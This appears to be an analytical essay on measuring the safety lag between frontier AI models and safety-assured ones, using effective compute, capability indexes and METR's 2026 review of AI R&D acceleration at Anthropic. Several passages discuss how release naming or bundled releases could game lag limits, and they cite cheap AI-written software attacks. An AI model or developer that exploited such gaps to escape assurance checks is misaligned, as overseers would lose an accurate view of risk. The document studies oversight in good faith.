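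Counting generations by whole version numbers can miss changes that matter for safety. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had made public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests. The whole-number rule puts GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same generation. If only GPT-6 Astra had been assured, the lag would be zero, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed a threshold that led OpenAI to strengthen its protections.

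Many developers sell several tiers of model at once, and these don't form a single sequence. Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025) counts three major releases in two months, but these were the middle, small and large models of one family. A tier's price isn't a reliable guide to its capability either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the cheaper Sol comes within half a point of Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

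One model can have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on the one available for general use. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* describes the same arrangement for the next version, with Mythos restricted to vetted organisations. This is plainly one step in capability, but the count is less clear for assurance, because a reviewer can apply the same capability tests to both configurations and still has to check each one's safeguards and users separately.

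Outsiders also can't tell when to count an unreleased model. At the US government's request, only selected partners could use GPT-5.6 for about two weeks before the public got access. Anthropic let partners use Fable 5.2 early too. On the day Anthropic released it, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of an open conjecture about quantum computing, which it said it had obtained with a non-public Anthropic model. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that this was Fable 5.2. If it wasn't, there was at least one more generation that outsiders couldn't place in the sequence. Adding the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR found to the number of public releases could count a model twice, since one of them may have come out later under a public name.

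### Splitting one release into three

Suppose a developer has an assured model, A, and finishes a more capable one, B. If it releases B under one name, the safety lag is one generation. If it sells B in three sizes, each with its own name, and each name counts as a generation, the lag is three. The strongest model is the same in both cases. The smaller models add no danger unless they are so much cheaper that more people use them, and the lag doesn't measure price or access.

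OpenAI did something like this on 9 July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which score 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. If GPT-5.5 had been the newest assured model before the release, the lag afterwards would have been one generation counting by version number and three counting by name. Terra scores about the same as GPT-5.5 and Luna scores less, so neither advanced the frontier.

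The split does change the amount of testing. If the three models were trained separately, a safeguard that works on Sol might fail on Luna, so testers would have to check it on all three. The number of model names is a reasonable measure of that work but a bad one of danger.

The opposite tactic is more worrying. A developer can hold back three modest improvements and release them together as one large one. The measured lag falls from three generations to one, but testers face the whole jump at once, with no experience of the intermediate models in use. A limit on the number of unassured generations would encourage this if it counted public releases. The Astra line went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 with no public 6.1, and the numbering alone isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI skipped a number or kept a model back.

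Under Epoch's record rule, splitting a release into three models on the same day does not add records, because only the highest-scoring model can take the lead. Staggering the releases can still add records. If the frontier stands at 158 and a developer releases models scoring 159, 160 and 161 a week apart, it sets three records, but it would set only one if it released the strongest first.

Counting pretraining runs or fixed multiples of compute avoids the problem of names, because renaming a model doesn't change how much computation went into it. But outsiders can count names from press releases, whereas they would need OpenAI's training records to apply either rule to its models from that year.

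## Effective compute

Training compute doesn't depend on how models are named, but it leaves out improvements in training methods. GPT-5 took about 210 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is 1.2 generations if each generation is a 100-fold increase. Suppose that better methods also tripled what developers got from each unit of compute every year. Over the five years between the two models, that would add a factor of 243. Effective compute would then have grown about 51,000-fold, or 2.4 generations, which is close to the two that the names suggest.

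Effective compute combines both gains in one number:

E = C × A

Effective compute is C × A, where C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the methods of some reference date. If the old methods needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and today's need 25, A is 4. A developer that spends 300 units with today's methods therefore has 1,200 units of effective compute, because the old methods would have needed 1,200 to produce an equally good model.

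Measured in effective compute, the safety lag is a multiple, M, equal to the effective compute of the most capable model divided by that of the most capable assured model. If A is the same at every scale of training, M does not depend on the reference date, which cancels out in the division.

C is the easier factor to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 2.6 million A100s a week at full speed. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

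### How researchers estimate efficiency

A can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from the compute that successive models need to reach the same score. The most direct way is to choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth as much compute and scored higher. A tenfold gain in 7.5 months is equivalent to about 40-fold a year.

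Few models score close to any given level, so a single unusual pair can produce an absurd rate of efficiency improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post, uses this pair to show how noisy the method is.

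*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits one equation to data on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers enlarge a model and its training data. The paper assumes that better methods act like a steady increase in both, so that a 2022 model performs like a somewhat larger 2016 model trained on somewhat more data. The best-fitting rate of increase implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

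This rate, projected back to 2014, gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Developers' training compute grew about a million times over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that large.

Text prediction is some distance from what people want AI systems to do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, using the approach behind Epoch's index. They related the score S to training compute C as follows:

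S = k ln C + b

Here k is how much the score rises when a developer adds compute without changing its methods, and b is the quality of those methods. The estimate takes two steps.

1. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so differences in score within a family should come from compute. The average k was 0.168.
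2. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model by subtracting k ln C from its score. Among the models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.

If b rises by 0.297 in a year, a developer can reach the same score with ln C lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, so the compute it needs falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to the score each year, and better methods add 0.30. The total, 0.57, is reasonably close to the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 a year.

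The weak point is k, which is estimated from 12 models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold efficiency gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it, so their overall range is 1- to 50-fold per year.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | What it measures |
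|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 times | 1 to 50 | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 9 times | 3 to 40 | Models with the best methods for their date |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | About 10 times | 2 to 50 | A best guess for all stages of training |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |

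The estimates disagree partly because they differ in what they count. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and omits reinforcement learning and other later stages, where much of the recent progress has happened. All the estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress, because cleaner data, like a better algorithm, reduces the compute a model needs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the gain.

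The result also depends on the score one chooses. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show this for image classifiers. The compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, or fell about 3-fold a year. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, or fell about 250,000-fold a year. Models reached high scores only recently, so the rates for those scores are estimated from a few models over a short period.

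Some developers have better methods than others on any given date, but statistical estimates usually assume that all are equally good. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper found. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates differences between developers from improvements they all share. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61 times between developers, and that shared improvements produced a gain of only 7.5 times over a period in which compute grew nearly 5,000 times. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes about 5.3 years to grow that much, and an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would have come to more than 300 times over those years.

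There may also be progress on some tasks and almost none on others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted the relationship on older models and tested it on newer ones. It held on four of the six benchmarks, so newer methods had done little to raise the best scores attainable on those four with the same compute. In mathematics, the best attainable score kept rising.

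Given these results, a factor of 3 per year is a reasonable low estimate for the frontier, and a factor of 6 to 10 is plausible if one includes later stages of training. None of the results is precise enough to support a second significant figure.

### Frontier progress and catching up

The estimates of 16 and 60 times a year measure something different from the others. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how far improved methods raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

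*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes the same two effects from the point of view of model developers. As methods and chips improve, more people can afford a given level of performance, and everyone can get higher performance for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The companies with the largest budgets benefit too, so they can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

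Catching up can be faster because the leading model already exists. Other developers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train smaller models on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. But distillation can't advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

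A commenter on Scher's post objected that the results depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, making later models look very efficient by comparison. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and recalculated. His weighted average fell from 57 times a year to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the estimates too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were close, at 20 times for Scher and about 13 for the commenter.

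A safety lag measures how far the strongest model has moved beyond the strongest assured one, so calculating it requires the frontier rate. Using the catch-up rate would exaggerate the lag. That rate is useful instead for estimating how long a dangerous capability takes to reach developers who have not built the safeguards. If the first model with the capability took 10^26 operations to train and efficiency improves 16-fold each year, someone could reproduce it with 10^24 operations after about 20 months. If efficiency improves 3-fold each year, that would take more than four years.

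### Converting a multiple into months

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^T in T years. The frontier therefore takes T years to cover a gap of M when g^T = M, which gives

T = ln M / ln g

The annual factor g is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. If compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, g is 15. A fourfold gap in effective compute then corresponds to ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about 6 months.

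If developers made two years' worth of gains in one, effective compute would grow by a factor of 15 × 15 = 225 a year, and the same gap would be a lag of about 3 months. The formula also converts a lag in time into a factor of effective compute. A three-month lag is a factor of about 2 when g is 15 and about 3.9 when g is 225.

The disputed efficiency estimates affect the answer less than one might expect, because the formula uses their logarithms. The table below holds compute growth at fivefold a year.

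| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | How long a gap of 4 times lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 10.3 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 6.1 months |
| 6 times | 30 times | 4.9 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 4.3 months |
| 50 times | 250 times | 3.0 months |

The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of 50, but the durations differ only by a factor of about 3.4. This narrower range is useful only if the gap is already known to be fourfold, because calculating the gap also requires A.

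Growth in compute may not stay at 5 times a year either. Developers have been making training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If developers don't make up for this with more chips, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, and a fourfold gap in effective compute would last 7 months instead of 6.

The imaginary developer releases a model every 6 months with 10 times the effective compute of the last, so g is 100. Its lag of 100 times converts to exactly 12 months, the age of its newest assured model. The formula treats progress as smooth, so it does not give the 6 months since a stronger model overtook that one.

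### Why measure a lag in effective compute

Effective compute grows with what developers put into a model, so it doesn't depend on how they divide their progress into releases. Suppose one developer releases a model every six months with 10 times the effective compute of the last, and another makes the same progress but releases every month, in steps of about 1.5 times. If the newest model each has assured is a year old, the first developer's assurance is two generations behind and the second's is twelve, but both lag by a factor of 100 in effective compute. The lag in effective compute also stays the same if a developer holds back three improvements to release them together, or releases a model in three sizes.

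Developers can also track effective compute during training. Before a run starts, they know roughly how much compute it will use, and they can count the operations as it proceeds. They can therefore pause to test a partly trained model each time effective compute grows by a set multiple, as some company safety policies require. A rule based on releases could not catch a model that became dangerous during training.

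Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can't know a new model's effective compute in advance, since A depends on how well the finished model performs. But the developer can estimate it by training small models with the old and new methods, comparing the results, and extrapolating to the full run. The extrapolation may be wrong, especially for methods that behave differently at large scale, so a cautious developer would test earlier than its estimate requires.

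### Reasoning models and compute at run time

Much of the evidence for the formula comes from pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually added around 1% to the total. Reasoning models weaken this argument, since developers improve them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Scher notes that xAI used a lot of compute after pretraining for Grok 4, though he thinks that for most of the models he studied, compute after pretraining was under 10% of pretraining compute. Few developers publish how much compute they use after pretraining.

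Measured by training compute alone, the frontier can appear to move backward, as with GPT-5. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and a comment on Scher's post puts GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10^26, about three times as much.

In the formula, effective compute can rise while C falls if A rises by more. On the scale Ho and colleagues used in 2025, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, that difference of 0.56 equals a gain of about 28-fold in effective compute. Since C fell to a third, A must have risen about 85-fold in five months. That figure reasonably describes how much more capable GPT-5 was, but it is hard to believe as a measure of better training methods. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not, so part of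 the gain comes from the compute OpenAI uses to run the model.

Using more compute to run a model can make up for much less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users are willing to use to run them.

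Scher replied that running a model is cheap compared with what attackers can afford, citing research in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success. His critic agreed that such small costs would hardly matter if the tasks models do today were catastrophically risky, but thought models were far from that point. The critic argued that cost does matter for the hardest tasks on which models are now economically useful. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each, much more than $24 but still within reach of a criminal group.

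*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time compute in any measure of this kind. For a safety lag, the simplest way to do this is to compare both models at the same run-time budget. Testers would also have to establish that the model is safe at the highest budget its users can buy, because a result at a lower budget is weak evidence of what the model can do when it reasons for a hundred times as long.

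### Efficiency at different scales

Multiplying C by A assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, which is not true of every method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times.

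Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2023 to two changes of this kind. One was the move to transformers, and the other, known as Chinchilla, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the other innovations they tested save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, and together give less than a tenfold gain.

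As a result, the size of a lag in effective compute depends on the reference model. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold. At that rate, training a transformer with four times as much compute increases its advantage over an LSTM by a factor of about 1.8. The same step therefore counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute if the reference is a transformer, and about a sevenfold increase if it is an LSTM. Using a recent reference model keeps this error small.

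The effect of a slowdown in compute growth also becomes harder to predict. If A rises partly because C rises, efficiency growth will slow too when a developer stops adding compute. A fourfold gap would then last longer than the 15 months calculated with g = 3.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at 10^18 operations at most and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch also points out in its newsletter that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

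### Figures that developers keep private

Outsiders can't calculate a lag in effective compute without knowing C and A for both models, and leading developers publish neither. Spending is a rough guide to C. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But companies also use compute to run experiments and serve customers, so outsiders can't infer the size of any one training run from total spending.

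Guessing A is even harder. Developers' efficiency differs by a factor of up to 61, so an industry average could be badly wrong for a particular company. If a company published its true value, rivals would learn how far its methods had advanced. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute, though they thought it suitable for decisions inside companies, which have the data.

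A developer could disclose the ratio of effective compute between its newest model and its newest assured model without revealing either factor, and auditors with access to its records could check the calculation. The developer and auditors would still have to agree on a performance measure, since a model's gain in effective compute may be 4 times when measured on general knowledge and 20 times when measured on mathematics. If the developer chose the measure, it could pick the one that shows the smallest gap.

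### Equal multiples, unequal danger

A fourfold increase in effective compute can be harmless at one point and dangerous at another. Pilz and colleagues describe thresholds, where a small increase in compute brings a large jump in ability, as happened when language models learned to add three-digit numbers. Tasks can also have ceilings, where more compute stops helping. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a hundredfold increase in compute would make almost no practical difference there.

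Danger also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler include how many people want to misuse it, whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society has adapted. If hospitals fix their software faster next year, the same fourfold lag will expose them to less risk, although nothing in the formula has changed.

Defenders of effective compute can reply that it only has to indicate when to test. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase, a model can pass a dangerous threshold by at most a factor of four before the next test. Testing every few months or every generation sets no such limit, because effective compute can grow by any amount in between. But the fourfold limit holds only if the tests detect the danger and the developer waits for the results before scaling further.

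The reply also does not cover specialised systems, which can be dangerous with very little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could be crucial to developing biological weapons. A lag calculated from the largest language models would not reflect such tools.

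## Capability scores, and one real assessment in every unit

A capability index scores what the finished model can do, so it doesn't need private training figures. Anyone with access to a model can run the tests, so outsiders can estimate the gap between two released models.

### How many tests become one score

No single benchmark can follow AI progress for long. A test hard enough for the newest models gives models from three years ago scores near zero, and a test that suited those older models gives every new one nearly full marks. Epoch's index gets round this with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, on the same scale. The model's score depends on the distance between them:

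score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The slope α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. A model that scores 88% is therefore three units more capable than one that scores 27%.

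Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so Epoch estimates them together, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of results. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link the tests together. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150.

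A safety lag in points is the score of the most capable model minus the score of the most capable assured one. Few people have a feel for a gap of 7 points, but dividing it by an earlier rate of progress turns it into time:

years of past progress = gap in points / points gained per year in a reference period

Epoch puts recent frontier progress at 14 points a year, so 7 points is half a year of past progress. If the developer covered that distance in three months, the calendar lag is three months. The two measures agree only while progress matches the reference rate. If progress runs at *a* times that rate, a calendar lag of *L* months is *a* × *L* months of past progress. The reference period matters as much as the score, because a slow period makes every later gap look large.

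### Whether every point is worth the same

Dividing one gap in points by another makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, just as a degree Celsius is the same temperature difference at 10 degrees and at 30. Critics of capability indexes argue that no existing scale has this property.

A logistic curve sets the distances between models in Epoch's index, so a rise from 27% to 50% on a test counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch chose this curve by convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the results about as well while spacing the models differently. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

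The tests also change along with the models, because people who build benchmarks aim for questions that separate the best current systems. Some of the steadiness in the index may therefore come from how they choose questions. If each new set of tests covers a wider range of difficulty than the last, acceleration could show up as a straight line. The fitting procedure can distinguish this from steady progress only if the assumption about the curve is right.

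Scales that rank models in the same order but space them differently can disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a developer's best model scores 130 in October 2023, 150 in October 2025 and 170 in October 2026. Measured in points, progress doubles from 10 a year to 20. If real ability doubles with every 10 points, it goes from 1 to 4 to 16, and progress becomes eight times as fast. If real ability is instead the square root of the points above 130, it goes from 0 to 4.5 to 6.3, and progress slows by about a sixth.

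Real measures disagree in this way. Epoch's index has risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. If every extra hour of task length were the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all the progress before it.

The objection doesn't affect the order of the models, so it doesn't affect a lag measured in calendar time either. Claims about rates are more vulnerable to it, some more than others. Choosing a different curve mostly changes the gaps between neighbouring models, not the long-run trend. A sudden bend in one developer's trend is also hard to attribute to the scale, because rivals whose models passed through the same scores should show a bend at the same level. This check doesn't work for scores that only one developer has reached, as with Anthropic's unreleased models.

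### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and how much Anthropic spent running AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

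The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which covers Anthropic's internal and public models. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's gain on benchmarks matched the gain from October 2023 to October 2025.

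The confidence interval reflects uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Most of the METR staff on the project nonetheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and said they would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Their judgement also drew on non-public evidence.

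When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The two explanations affect a safety lag differently. If the early scores were too low, "two years of past progress" refers to two unusually slow years, and METR lists that possibility among the reasons it may have overestimated. If Anthropic tunes less, its scores are probably a better guide to real ability than other companies' scores.

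METR limited its claim to "well-specified tasks" because AECI consists largely of problems whose answers are easy to check. A model can get much better at these without improving as much at open-ended work. METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

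Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, to the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document.

### Where the speed-up came from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but the amount was growing no faster. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but none explained why it lasted.

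METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but calls this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the acceleration is the extra 0.9 in 1.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9. Without AI help, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, people using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because an individual's speed differs from the company's.

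Even an accurate poll of researchers' productivity would not directly measure how much faster research is progressing. An earlier METR note (2026) explains that research depends on both labour and compute, so a company whose researchers each get twice as much done does not progress twice as fast. Its author guesses that overall progress would double when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive.

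The weight of compute in that calculation is the basis for a different explanation. As Denain and Wu describe in an analysis for Epoch AI, a company also uses compute before the final training run to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models it never releases. Tadepalli, in a reply to METR's assessment, argues that this research compute explains much of the speed-up. METR's finding about training compute does not rule that out, because a developer can run many more experiments without its final runs growing any faster.

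Anthropic could probably have paid for more experiments. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. But research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before, or if each experiment started to produce more results. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal records to check this.

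The two explanations also overlap. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by research compute. If AI quadruples the useful labour and compute stays level, the pace doubles. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its compute, the pace also doubles, and the benchmark curve looks the same. In the second case, either change alone would have raised the pace by only 41%, so there is no single correct way to say how much of the gain came from AI. More agents can use more compute, and extra compute helps little without enough people or agents to design the experiments.

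The dispute matters for predicting the next lag but not for measuring a lag, because the strongest model is just as far ahead of the assured one whatever caused its lead. If Tadepalli is right, the pace depends heavily on how much hardware Anthropic can buy. If METR is right, each new model may speed up work on the next.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and state whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster.

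Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the post that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so worsen the risks METR is worried about. It is hard to see how a developer could publish that evidence without also teaching its rivals. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and the same secrecy protects its commercial position.

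Full publication might not have settled the question. METR notes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public has METR's judgement, the AECI estimate and a general description of the rest. The redactions most affect the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, since Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

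### The models of 15 July

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as this assessment. Anthropic had released the risk report on 14 August. The report covers the company's models up to 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the danger from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

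METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company set at roughly two years of progress in one year.

The disagreement involved a very small difference. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version, available to METR, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's own interval for a similar quantity runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available method can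 distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's complaint was therefore about what the public had learned. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's review of the February report, published on 8 May, rejected the report's argument, but this time METR accepted the conclusion that risk was low. If assurance requires outside reviewers to agree, the assurance frontier reached the July models on 5 November, but it did not reach them if assurance also requires that the developer's own warning threshold clearly hasn't been crossed.

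The verdict covers only one danger. According to the same risk report, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some of Anthropic's traffic for about 11 months ending in April 2026, and the company had not noticed. Any safety lag calculated for biological misuse during those months was too small if the classifiers were counted as working.

### One review in four units

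The table measures the delay between the date the risk report covers, 15 July, and the date of METR's review, 5 November.

| Unit | Delay | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 113 | Nothing beyond the two dates |
| Training runs completed since | 2, possibly 3 | That the list of unreleased models is complete |
| Effective compute | About 5 times | 15-fold growth a year before October 2025, and 1.9 times that pace since |
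| Past progress | About 7 months | That AECI points are equal, and that the average pace since October 2025 held |

The 113 days consist of 28 before METR began work, 78 at Anthropic and 7 before publication. Anthropic took 30 days to publish its own report, so that would be the delay if the developer's word were enough. The outside review took most of the remaining time, but METR was doing its larger study of acceleration in the same weeks, so a narrower review might have been faster.

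These 113 days measure the age of the evidence, which is longer than the time since a stronger model overtook the July models. The training run for the next unreleased model, Model 3, ended in August or September. If Model 3 was stronger than Model 2, then for 36 to 96 days its developer had had a more capable model than any METR had reviewed. Outsiders don't know exactly when the training run ended, or when Anthropic's staff began to use the model.

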